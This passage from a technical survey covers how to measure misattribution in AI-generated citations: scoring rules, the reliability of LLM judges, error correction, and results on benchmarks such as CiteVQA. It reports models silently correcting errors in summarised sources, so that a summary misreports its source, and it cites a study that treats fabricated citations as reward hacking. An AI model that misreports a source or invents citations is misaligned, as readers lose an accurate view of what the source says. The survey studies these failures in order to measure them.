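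Graders can also miss a wrong name. After the adjustment, the model credited a line by Marianne Williamson to Marian Wright Edelman, but the appendix lists the answer as true. A model that got all seven questions wrong would lose less than one percentage point on the whole benchmark.

### Silent correction of a source

A summary tells the reader what a text says, so a model can misreport a source in a summary without citing anything. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks for a summary of a student's essay. The essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, but the summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, so the teacher never learns of the student's mistake. The summary misreports the essay, yet a fact-checker would score it above a faithful summary because what it says about Confucius is true.

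To measure how often this happens, they took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names of people, places and other entities with false ones. They did this in two ways:

- **Noise:** they converted a name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, added random noise, and substituted the word whose numbers were closest to the result.
- **Swap:** they asked a language model for a different name of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein.

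Eight models then summarized the altered texts, or rephrased them while preserving their meaning. A program counted a silent correction whenever the original name appeared in the output and the planted one didn't. The first four numeric columns below give silent corrections as a percentage of all planted errors. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, counts only the cases where the summary contained at least one of the two names.

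| Model | Summary, noise | Summary, swap | Rephrasing, noise | Rephrasing, swap | Summary, noise, if either name appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.88 | 2.53 | 5.37 | 2.75 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 5.35 | 2.11 | 10.47 | 2.28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.81 | 1.51 | 2.39 | 1.52 | 19 |
| o1 | 3.88 | 1.91 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 25 |
| o4-mini | 7.65 | 3.54 | 4.98 | 3.09 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.78 | 1.86 | 5.44 | 2.19 | 20 |
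| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.84 | 1.51 | 2.60 | 1.44 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.88 | 1.52 | 1.21 | 1.35 | 6 |

The published rates look low mainly because summaries leave out most names. GPT-4o's summaries contained neither the original name nor the erroneous one for 83% of the noise errors. When they contained one, GPT-4o silently restored the original about a third of the time, compared with about 10% for swapped names.

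The swap results are probably the better guide to ordinary mistakes. The noise method replaces even a long name with a single word, which may look more like a typing error than a false claim, so a model might reasonably correct it. Repeated names are also a problem because the paper is inconsistent about whether it changed every mention of a name or only the first. If later mentions stayed correct, a model could have copied the right name from them. When Li, Zhang and colleagues excluded repeated names, GPT-4o's rate for swaps in the first quarter of a text fell from 4.39% to 1.67%.

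They conclude that larger models correct more. This holds within the Llama family for noise errors, and for GPT-4o compared with GPT-4o-mini. But o4-mini, a small reasoning model, had the highest rate in both summary tests, so size alone doesn't explain the results.

They also report that models correct names far more often when the names appear near the start of a text. With noise errors, GPT-4o corrected 11.81% of names in the first quarter and 0.97% in the last. Much of this difference comes from summaries mentioning early names more often. Among names that appeared in the summary in either form, the rates were about 41% and 21%.

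In a multiple-choice test, the models read an altered text and chose between the original name and the planted one. GPT-4.1 chose the planted name for 64% of swaps and 40% of noise errors. For Llama 3.2 3B, the corresponding figures were 83% and 66%. The prompt asked for answers based on the context but didn't specify that the models should keep the text's mistakes, so some may have interpreted it as asking for the true answer.

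When the prompt told models to use only the supplied text and not their own knowledge, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o silently corrected about half as many noise errors in summaries. An accuracy check against the real world would show that improvement as a decline, because the summaries would repeat more of the planted errors.

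## Scoring content and attribution separately, then together

To count misattributions, an evaluator has to grade the content and the attribution of the same item and keep the two grades together. This takes five steps:

1. Choose the unit: a whole answer, a single claim or a single citation.
2. Grade each unit's content against a reference, without looking at the citation.
3. Grade its attribution by the chosen test, such as support or reliance.
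4. Sort the units into the four outcomes, with content right or wrong and attribution right or wrong.
5. Report the count for each outcome, and calculate any rates from those counts.

Hiding the citation during step 2 matters because a link to a respected publisher can make a doubtful claim look true. An evaluator with an answer key can easily do this by deleting the citations before grading.

In step 3 the grader has to judge from the source alone. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, gives its LLM judge strict instructions for this. The judge may read the user's question to learn which patient a claim is about, but only the quoted guideline passage counts as evidence. If the quotation contradicts any part of the claim, the verdict is "contradicted", even if the quotation supports the other parts. If two verdicts fit equally well, the judge picks the stricter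 one.

### Citation recall and citation precision

The usual scores for attribution alone come from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). In its benchmark, ALCE, a system answers questions from a large collection of text split into 100-word passages, and cites up to three passages for each statement (usually one sentence).

*Citation recall* measures whether statements have enough support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, read together, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0. The response's recall is the average score of its statements.

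*Citation precision* looks for citations that contribute nothing. Write φ(*P*, *s*) = 1 if the passages *P* entail the statement *s*, and 0 if they don't. For a statement with a set of citations *C*, a citation *c* is irrelevant if

φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the statement alone and the other cited passages support the statement without it. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and it is not irrelevant. The response's precision is the average of its citations' scores.

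Suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5. Passages 4 and 5 support the sentence only when taken together, and passage 2 is irrelevant, so the sentence has a recall of 1 and a precision of two thirds. A redundant passage that supports the whole sentence by itself would not lower precision. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite several sources for an important claim.

Neither score counts misattributions separately. Recall gives a statement 0 whether its citation is missing or wrong. Precision gives 0 to every citation on a statement that lacks full support, even a sound citation. In the Kinshasa example, a model that cites only the report of the coup scores 0 on both, just as it would if it had cited an unrelated page.

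Precision can also penalize a reasonable citation when a sentence contains more than one claim. *ALiiCE* (2024), which scores citations claim by claim, describes a sentence with two sources, one that supports the whole sentence and one that supports only one of its claims. ALCE marks the second source as irrelevant, even though it is good evidence for that claim.

The two scores also don't measure whether the statement is true. A system that copies the top search result word for word and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores. ALCE detects this copying only because it scores fluency and correctness too.

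### Scores that combine the two grades

The *joint score* is the share of all answers in which content and attribution are both right. The *conditional misattribution rate* is the share of answers with right content whose attribution is wrong. If *n* is the number of answers, *C* the number with right content and *J* the number with both right, then

joint score = *J* ÷ *n*

conditional misattribution rate = (*C* − *J*) ÷ *C*

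The two equally accurate systems in the previous section have joint scores of 85% (System A) and 35% (System B). Their conditional rates are about 6% and 61%.

The joint score counts an answer only if its content and citation are both right, which suits a user who needs both. But it doesn't show what went wrong. A system that gets 35 answers right and cites all of them correctly also scores 35%, though it needs a different fix from System B. The conditional rate distinguishes the two, at 0% for that system and 61% for System B. But it ignores how often a system is right, so a system can look good by answering only a few easy questions correctly and citing those well. Reports should therefore give the number of correct answers alongside each score.

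*Filtered recall* applies the same condition to recall, averaging it over correctly answered questions only. Buchmann and Gurevych know in advance which supplied documents a reader needs to confirm each answer, and they define recall as the share of those documents that appear among the model's first *k* citations. The limit of *k* stops a model from raising its score by citing everything. If wrong answers were included, a model would lose marks for failing to cite evidence for an answer that no evidence supports.

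"Recall" therefore has two meanings. A model that cites one of the two Kinshasa documents scores 0 under ALCE's definition and 0.5 under Buchmann and Gurevych's. Filtered recall measures missing evidence, so a wrong citation lowers it only by taking the place of a right one. The filter also selects different questions for each model, which can make scores hard to compare. On one set of multi-step questions, Qwen3-0.6B had a filtered recall of 50.0 and Qwen3-1.7B had 40.9, but Qwen3-0.6B had answered only 1.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 29.7% for Qwen3-1.7B.

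*Strict Attributed Accuracy* (SAA) is a joint score for documents. In CiteVQA, where the model has to mark regions of a PDF as its evidence, Ma and colleagues give each answer a score of 1 if

answer grade ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or evidence recall ≥ 0.6)

and 0 otherwise. An LLM judge gives the answer grade, from 0 to 5, by comparing the answer with the key. It also grades relevance from 0 to 5, according to how well the marked regions support the answer. Evidence recall needs no judge. It is the share of the crucial regions that the model marked, where a match requires the two boxes to share at least half of the total area they cover. To find the crucial regions, Ma and colleagues hid each piece of evidence in turn and checked whether a strong model could still answer.

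The "or" is there because a model may find good evidence that the answer key omits. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to calculate how much an energy gap in niobium dioxide widens. It correctly subtracted 0.14 from 0.40 electronvolts but matched only half of the crucial evidence, which is below the threshold. The answer still passed because the judge rated the relevance of its evidence at 4.

The recall route has a loophole, because marking more regions can raise recall but never lower it. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) trained a model whose citations rose from 2.1 to 4.6 regions per answer. Its SAA rose from 22.4% to 33.8%, while its citation precision fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. They therefore also calculated a stricter SAA without the recall route. Most of the gain remained, with the stricter score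 rising from 19.1% to 27.4%.

Liu and colleagues also use SAA to calculate a conditional misattribution rate, which is the share of answers graded 4 or higher that have an SAA of 0.

### Why two separate averages are not enough

Many evaluations publish one average for content and another for attribution. Suppose 90 of 100 answers have the right content and 60 have the right attribution. Of the 40 answers with the wrong attribution, at most 10 also have the wrong content, so 30 to 40 are misattributions, with the right content but the wrong source. That leaves 50 to 60 answers that are right on both counts. The conditional rate, the share of answers with the right content that credit the wrong source, could be anything from 33% to 44%.

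The same reasoning gives general bounds. Let *A* be the number of answers with right attribution. *J* can't be larger than *C* or *A*. It also can't be too small, because only *n* − *C* answers have wrong content, and any right attributions beyond that number must belong to answers with right content. So

max(0, *C* + *A* − *n*) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*C*, *A*)

The number of misattributions is *M* = *C* − *J*, which gives

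max(0, *C* − *A*) ≤ *M* ≤ min(*C*, *n* − *A*)

If 70 of 100 answers have the right content and 70 have the right source, the number with the right content but the wrong source could be anywhere from 0 to 30. At 30, that would be 43% of the answers with the right content.

Multiplying the averages narrows the range to a single estimate, but it assumes that getting the content right has no bearing on getting the source right. In the first example, 0.9 × 0.6 gives 54 answers with both right and 36 misattributions. Buchmann and Gurevych found that most models cited more of the needed evidence on questions they answered correctly, by up to about 14 points. If attribution grades follow the same pattern, multiplying overstates the number of misattributions. The counts for the four outcomes give that number directly.

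The bounds also require both averages to describe the same units. In one ALCE test, ChatGPT scored 40.4 for correctness, the share of expected short answers that appeared in its responses, and 73.6 for citation recall, the share of its sentences that were fully supported by their citations. Because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of sentences, they can't be used to calculate a misattribution rate.

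CiteVQA's published averages can be misread in a similar way. GPT-5.4 has an answer score of 87.1 and an SAA of 59.0. The answer score is an average grade, rescaled from 4.355 out of 5, not the percentage of answers graded 4 or higher, so the 28-point gap can't be read as the share of misattributed answers. If the judge gives whole-number grades, the percentage graded 4 or higher could be as low as 68% (with all the rest graded 3) or as high as 100%. The share of answers with right content and wrong evidence could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 41%.

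### How the unit and the denominator change the rate

Consider ten answers, each with three claims and one citation per claim:

- In four answers, every claim and every citation is right.
- In four answers, every claim is right but one citation is wrong.
- One answer has a false claim copied accurately from its source. Its other two claims and their citations are right.
- One answer has a false claim and two true ones, and all three citations are wrong.

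| Unit and rule | Both right | Content right, source wrong | Content wrong, source right | Both wrong | Conditional misattribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 22 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| Answer, if every claim and citation must be right | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Answer, if every claim but only most citations must be right | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 8 (0%) |

The same text gives a rate of 0%, 21% or 50%, depending on the scoring rule. The strict answer-level rule fails an answer for one bad citation even if two others are good, so longer answers have more chances to fail. It also misses two misattributed claims in the last answer, because that answer contains a false claim and is excluded from the denominator. The lenient rule misses every misattribution. Claim-level counting avoids these problems, although it gives long answers more weight and requires someone to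 split the text into claims consistently.

Counting citations has its own problem, because extra citations can lower the error rate without reducing the number of unsupported claims. Seven of the 30 citations are wrong, or 23%. If the model added a second sound source to each of the 22 claims whose content and attribution are already right, 7 of 52 citations would be wrong, or 13%.

The misattribution rate also depends on the denominator. At claim level, the six misattributions are 21% of the true claims, 20% of all claims and 86% of the claims with a wrong source. The first percentage measures how often a true claim has a wrong source, the second how often a reader encounters a misattribution, and the third how often a claim with a wrong source is true. If a paper reports "a misattribution rate of 20%" without naming the denominator, readers can't tell which of these it means.

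The unit of scoring should depend on how the output will be used. For a short factual question with one citation, scoring the answer as a whole is enough. For a report that people will quote sentence by sentence, it is better to score each claim. Citation-level counts help show whether a system pads its answers with irrelevant links.

### Missing citations and pages that won't open

Claims with no citation and claims whose source won't open don't fit any of the four outcomes, so each group needs its own count.

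Suppose 900 answers have the right content. The cited page supports 560 of them and fails to support 250. Another 50 have no citation, and 40 cite a page that won't open. The misattribution rate is 31% among the 810 answers whose source a grader can read. Dividing by all 900 answers instead lowers it to 28%. Dividing by 900 and also counting the missing and unreachable sources as failures raises it to 38%.

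The last of these choices is easy to make by accident. CiteVQA gives an SAA of 0 to a correct answer with no marked region, so the conditional rate derived from it includes missing citations. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B for box coordinates, only 33% of its responses contained a usable box. Many of the others described the evidence in words, by page number or table name. The model's conditional rate was 92%, but much of that came from failing to follow the format rather than choosing the wrong evidence. Liu and colleagues report the share of responses with a usable citation separately, so readers can see the difference.

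Unreachable sources call for a similar separation. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) distinguishes "fabricated" citations from "unverifiable" ones. Its automatic check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't tell a work that doesn't exist from one missing from its databases. The study therefore sent the 31,980 citations in those two categories to an LLM judge with web search. It did not recheck the citations that the automatic step had accepted as real, a shortcut that had worked on earlier data but failed on the new set. Evaluators should therefore hand-check a sample of the citations that pass an automatic check as well as those that fail.

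The study also had a rule for citations that are partly right. A real work with the wrong year or venue counts as real, but a real title with another work's authors counts as fabricated, because no such work exists.

Dropping the unreachable items can be reasonable if the evaluator reports how many there were and checks that they weren't unusual. Liu and colleagues kept only 719 of CiteVQA's 987 single-document questions because some PDFs had disappeared or changed. They confirmed that the mix of question types stayed the same.

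### How reliable are citation judges?

Everything above assumes that the grades are correct. Gao and colleagues found that ALCE's automatic grader agreed with people on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. That grader was an older model trained to detect entailment, but current LLM judges also make mistakes, concentrated in certain kinds of cases.

The best-known evidence that judges do worse on complex cases comes from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*. They generated questions, answers and citations from a database of facts, then removed or changed some of the facts. Judges had to classify the evidence as supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant. Without examples to learn from, GPT-4 had an F1 score, which here amounts to the share classified correctly, of 0.685 when a single source was enough and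 0.451 when it had to follow a chain of facts across several sources. Buchmann and Gurevych cite this work when they warn that judges' accuracy can fall to about 50%, which is why they built a benchmark with known evidence instead.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and not every model showed the drop even then. Llama 3.1 70B scored about 0.55 on both single sources and chains. The more lasting lesson is probably that judges often rated partial support as full support because the source and the answer shared keywords. In 200 partially supported answers, people found evidence for 58% of the individual facts, while GPT-4 found it for 84%, so a judge like GPT-4 would miss many misattributions.

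Training a judge for the task helped, but the gain didn't carry over well to other data. The judges that Hu and colleagues trained on their own data scored above 0.9 on it, but one of them, Vicuna-13B, scored only 0.38 on answers from ALCE.

Newer judges do better on some tests. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of New York appeals court decisions and asked whether each decision supported, refuted or didn't address a claim. The best model reached an accuracy of 0.97. The models had more trouble detecting missing support than contradiction, and performance dropped most when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cites. Only a quarter of the 3,396 claims were ones the decision didn't address, so a judge with an accuracy of 0.97 could still get about 12% of those wrong if all its errors fell on them.

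Judges did less well on web citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* tested eight judges on 624 claims with citations. When judging whether the source supported the claim, they had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.75 for recognizing sound citations, too close to rank them. Judges with similar scores still differed in whether they tended to pass bad citations or reject good ones, so an evaluator can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether the published rate is too high or too low. Because of the planted errors, only 18.4% of the citations in the test set supported their claims, so these scores may not carry over to ordinary answers.

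Asking several judges to vote doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a vote only averages the judges' different thresholds, and that the evaluator still needs human labels to set the right one. The citation-verifier test offers some evidence for this. When its six labeling judges disagreed about whether a source supported a claim, each matched the human reviewer's decision in only 43% to 67% of cases.

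A validation should compare grades item by item, because SAA depends on whether each individual grade reaches 4. Ma and colleagues checked CiteVQA's judge on 200 samples and found that its average grades were within 0.16 points of the human averages on the 5-point scale. A judge could match the averages this closely while grading half the answers too high and the other half too low.

### Correcting for known error rates

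If an evaluator knows how often the judge errs, simple arithmetic can correct the rate. Let *sensitivity* be the share of real misattributions that the judge flags, and *specificity* the share of sound attributions that it passes. If the true rate is *π*, the judge will flag a share

*r* = *π* × sensitivity + (1 − *π*) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the misattributions it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *π* gives

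*π* = (*r* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

If the judge has sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and flags 30% of correct answers as misattributed, the corrected rate is (0.3 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8, or 25%. With 1,000 correct answers, 250 of them misattributed, the judge would catch 225 misattributions and wrongly flag 75 of the 750 correctly attributed answers. That makes 300 flags, which matches the observed 30%.

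The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity when misattributions are in the minority. At a specificity of 0.8 instead of 0.9, it would be 14%. If this judge had flagged only 10% of the answers, the corrected rate would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag.

The error rates are themselves estimates from a hand-labeled sample, and the margin of error has to reflect that. If the judge grades *n* correct answers, and people label *m*₁ misattributed and *m*₀ sound ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

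[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *π*)² × sp(1 − sp)/*m*₀ + *π*² × se(1 − se)/*m*₁ ] ÷ (se + sp − 1)²

where se is sensitivity and sp is specificity. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 hand-labeled answers of each kind, the 25% in the example has a 95% margin of about 7 percentage points either way. Treating the error rates as exact would give a misleading margin of under 4 points. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments to this formula for small samples. They also suggest labeling a few answers of each kind first, then spending the remaining effort on the kind that adds more uncertainty. Here that is the sound attributions.

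The correction can make the estimate worse when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that errors in the calibration grow as the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, gets smaller. When the denominator is zero, the judge is no better than chance and the formula is undefined.

Calibrating a judge on one model's answers and reusing the figures for another is also risky. Fiedler tested this on graded answers to exam questions, not on citations. On biology questions, one judge's denominator was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison that used the same calibration for both models, the corrected result ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Each model's answers need their own hand-labeled sample, at least until the evaluator has shown that the judge's error rates are stable.

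### Why the judge must be validated on correct answers

Misattributions are especially hard to judge because the statement is true and the judge may have memorized it. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes an "attestation bias": models deciding whether one sentence implies another were more likely to answer yes if they had memorized the second as true, regardless of the first. A judge of citations does the same task, with the cited page as the first sentence and the model's claim as the second.

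Judges checking real text provide examples. *VeriTrail* (2025), which traces unsupported claims through multi-step systems, found that one judge marked a claim as fully supported although the evidence never described Alphabet and Oracle as technology giants, probably because the judge supplied that description from memory. Like the *Miranda* answer, some of the claims that models wrongly passed in Demir and Canbaz's test were sound law in general but absent from the cited decision.

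A judge's sensitivity is therefore likely to be lower on true statements than on false ones, and a validation set that mixes them will give the wrong correction. For example, if a judge flags 95% of unsupported false statements but only 70% of unsupported true ones, a validation set with equal numbers of each gives a sensitivity of 82.5%. If 25% of a set of correct answers are misattributed and the judge's specificity is 0.9, it flags 25% of the set. Correcting with the mixed sensitivity gives a misattribution rate of 21%, which is too low, while using the sensitivity for true statements gives the actual rate of 25%.

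The hand-labeled sample should contain only answers with correct content, and enough of them should cite a wrong source to measure how many the judge misses. If these answers are rare, the evaluator can create some by replacing the citation on a correct answer with another page on the same subject. Pages on unrelated subjects would be too easy to catch and would make the judge look better than it is.

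Errors in the content grades can also inflate the misattribution count. If the content grader marks a false answer with an unsupported citation as correct, the answer is counted as a misattribution. The human reviewers should therefore recheck the content of the answers they label.

### What to report

A published rate should come with the counts for the four outcomes and the following details:

- The test of the source (support, reliance, origination or authority), and whether partial support passes.
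- The unit, and for whole answers, the rule for combining several claims or citations into one grade.
- The denominator, such as all answers, answers with right content, or answers with right content and a readable source.
- The number of cited pages that the grader couldn't open, the date of the check, and whether the rate includes them.
- The number of answers or claims with no citation, counted separately from those with a wrong one.
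- The judge's model and instructions, its sensitivity and specificity on correct answers from each system tested, the size of the hand-labeled sample, and the rate before and after correction.

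## Results when the model is given the documents

Misattributions should be easiest to count when evaluators supply the documents, because they then know every source a model could properly cite. The results still vary widely. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited the right passage for essentially all its correct answers to single-source questions. In another, it got both the answer and the evidence right on only 33.7% of questions. The tests differ mainly in what a model has to identify as evidence and how it has to identify it.

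### Marking the evidence in a long PDF

GPT-5.2's 33.7% comes from CiteVQA, a benchmark that Ma and colleagues released in May 2026. A model receives one or more PDFs, answers a question about them, and gives the coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure that supports the answer. CiteVQA has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs, which average 40.6 pages. The PDFs are in English or Chinese and come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. About half the questions come with one document and the rest with several.

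To produce the questions, software split each page into elements, AI agents gathered related elements into a small package of evidence, and a language model wrote a question and answer from the package. Ma and colleagues discarded a question if a strong model couldn't answer it from the package, or if Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B could answer it without any document. They then masked each element in turn to find the crucial ones, and dropped any question that had none.

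Masking shows that a model needs these elements to answer from the package, but the PDF may contain other good evidence. Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA), the benchmark's joint score, therefore also accepts evidence that an LLM judge rates highly. The labels seem sound, since experts who reviewed 200 questions gave the evidence an average of 4.91 out of 5.

The table shows nine of the 20 models that Ma and colleagues tested. "Right page" is the share of pages with crucial evidence on which the model marked something, and "right element" is the share of crucial elements that its boxes matched.

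| Model | Answer score | SAA | Right page | Right element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 | 90.3 | 27.4 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 44.1 | 64.4 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7 | 69.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8 | 11.3 |
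| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 61.2 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.4 gave the best answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead on SAA. Among models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest SAA, at 22.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked something on 90% of the right pages but matched only 27% of the right elements, so a reader who followed its citations would usually reach the right page but look at the wrong part of it. On page numbers alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

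Scores also depended on the type and number of documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's SAA was 85.0 on academic and technical papers, while no model scored above 63.3 on newspapers, magazines and similar publications, whose layouts are less regular. When the evidence was spread over several documents instead of one, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 76.0 to 71.6 and GPT-5.4's fell from 61.7 to 55.1.

GPT-5.4 scored 25 points higher than GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tested are no longer new, and later ones may well do better, so anyone who needs a figure for a current model should rerun the test.

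### How many of the failures are misattributions?

The gap between a model's answer score and its SAA isn't a misattribution rate, because the answer score is an average grade. Ma and colleagues' breakdown of the failures is more useful. They sorted the answers with an SAA of 0 into four groups:

- The answer is wrong.
- The answer is right, but the model marked the wrong page or drew no box.
- The page is right too, but the box is around the wrong element.
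- The box is around the right element but badly drawn.

Wrong pages and wrong elements together made up 34.8% to 51.7% of the failures, depending on the model, and badly drawn boxes made up 1.0% to 5.0%. Wrong answers made up the remaining 43% to 64%, so about half of the SAA failures were not misattributions.

If GPT-5.4's failures fall within these ranges, its conditional misattribution rate, counting missing evidence, is about 20% to 28%. The same calculation gives 10% to 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the judge gave whole-number grades, Qwen3.6-Plus has a much higher rate, between 73% and 83%. Its average grade of 85.9 would then mean that at least 65% of its answers were right, but only 17.5% were both right and supported by good evidence.

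Image quality may explain part of the gap between closed and open models. The Gemini models received the original PDFs and the GPT models received full-resolution page images, but most of the open models received pages shrunk to fit their input limits. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8, while its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8. But resolution can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.6-Plus received full-resolution pages and scored 17.5, while Seed2.0-Pro received shrunken ones and scored 44.1.

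### Quotes instead of coordinates

Ma and colleagues found few badly drawn boxes, and conclude that models cite the wrong evidence rather than just drawing boxes inaccurately. But their categories can't fully separate the two errors. If a model picks the right table but gets its coordinates badly wrong, the box lands on something else and is counted as a wrong element or a wrong page.

One of the paper's examples suggests that this happens. The question asks what a contractor would charge per hour if a client renewed a contract for every optional year. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, and its text correctly cited the "Contract Optional Years" table in Appendix A. But its box marked a different price table, in which the first-year rate for a technical lead is $145 instead of $170. A reader who checked the answer against the boxed table would think it was wrong, even though the table cited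 in the text confirms it.

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues tested how much the coordinates matter. They gave six open models 719 of CiteVQA's single-document questions twice. The first time, the models gave coordinates as usual. The second time, the models quoted the text that supported their answer, and software located it. A layout parser had already divided every page into blocks, and a search tool matched each quote to the most similar block in the document. For a table or figure, the model could quote a row, a cell, a caption or a note.

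| Model | Conditional misattribution rate, coordinates | Conditional misattribution rate, quotes | Right element, coordinates | Right element, quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 41.2% | 0.3% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 92.1% | 47.0% | 1.3% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.3% | 65.4% | 4.0% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.1% | 40.5% | 8.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.9% | 48.0% | 0.3% | 29.9% |
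| Gemma-4-31B | 87.1% | 38.6% | 7.8% | 44.5% |

The conditional rate fell from 82–97% to 39–65%. Answer scores changed by no more than 2.3 points for five of the models. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell by 6.2 points, mostly because it did worse on calculations when it had no room to write out its working.

Could the software deserve the credit instead of the models? Quoting gave them ready-made blocks and a search tool, which they didn't have when they wrote coordinates. Liu and colleagues therefore tried each kind of help without the quotes, and measured the share of crucial elements found:

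- Moving each coordinate box to the block it overlapped most found 5% to 24% of the elements, less than quotes found for every model.
- Searching with only the question found 23% to 29%, again less than quotes for every model, though only slightly less for two of them.
- Searching with the question and the model's own answer found 33% to 43%. This beat the quotes for three of the six models.

Liu and colleagues take the last result as further evidence that a model's words indicate where its evidence is. But the result may show only that a good search tool can find support for a correct answer, whether or not the model could identify where the answer came from. The difference matters only if the citation is meant to show what the model relied on.

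CiteVQA's very low scores for open models are weak evidence that those models can't identify what supports their answers, because much of the score depends on whether they can write coordinates. Liu and colleagues' coordinate scores were 1 to 7 points lower than Ma and colleagues' for four of the five models that both teams tested, perhaps because the teams used different judges and settings, but quoting raised SAA by far more than this difference.

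Even with quotes, 39% to 65% of the correct answers still lacked adequate evidence, most often because the model never quoted the crucial element. Some of these failures are missing citations, especially for Qwen3.5-9B, which gave a usable quote in only about half its responses. The software also matches every quote to some block of the document, so an invented quote points to a real and plausible part of it.

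The comparison didn't include closed models, so it is unknown how many of GPT-5.4's failures come from the format. Gemini 3.1 Pro's SAA of 76.0 shows that a model can do well with coordinates. If a product highlights a box on the page, a wrong box misleads the reader even if the model could have quoted the right sentence.

### One page instead of forty

Models might also mark the wrong region because they have to search dozens of pages. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) removed that difficulty by supplying a single page. It tested 16 models with downloadable weights on 10,535 questions from existing datasets, asking for an answer and a box around the region that supports it.

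They also labeled the evidence by masking. They covered each element in turn and measured how much the probability of the known answer fell for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is a finer measure than whether a model still answers correctly. The element that caused the largest drop became the label. They discarded questions where the effect was small or where two elements had similar effects, so the test leaves out most answers that appear twice on a page or depend on two places. On a sample from one dataset, DocVQA, 98.9% of the remaining labels matched the choices of human annotators, or 88.0% if questions with faulty original answers count as errors.

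The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-32B, got both the answer and the box right on an average of 25.4% of questions across the source datasets, and the next best on 9.4%. So a long document isn't the main obstacle, at least for these models, and neither is finding the answer. When De Grandis and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B the correct answer and asked only for the box, it scored 46.8 for location accuracy, barely more than the 44.2 it scored with only the question.

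Training on labeled boxes raised Qwen3-VL-8B's joint score from 9.4% to 37.0%. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that writing coordinates is a skill most open models haven't learned. Some of the gain may come from learning what size of box the benchmark expects, since a box around one sentence of the right paragraph can count as wrong.

### Choosing from twenty numbered passages

In CiteControl, a benchmark by Buchmann and Gurevych, a model receives 20 short numbered passages and cites them by number. They tested 18 models on four sets of questions. RepliQA and BoolQ-M questions need one passage each. RepliQA's answers appear word for word in the passage, while BoolQ-M's are "yes" or "no". MuSiQue questions need a chain of two to four passages. NeoQA uses invented news stories, and its questions need either a chain of passages or a calculation of the time between two events.

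The scores below are filtered recall, the share of the needed passages that a model cited when its answer was correct.

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
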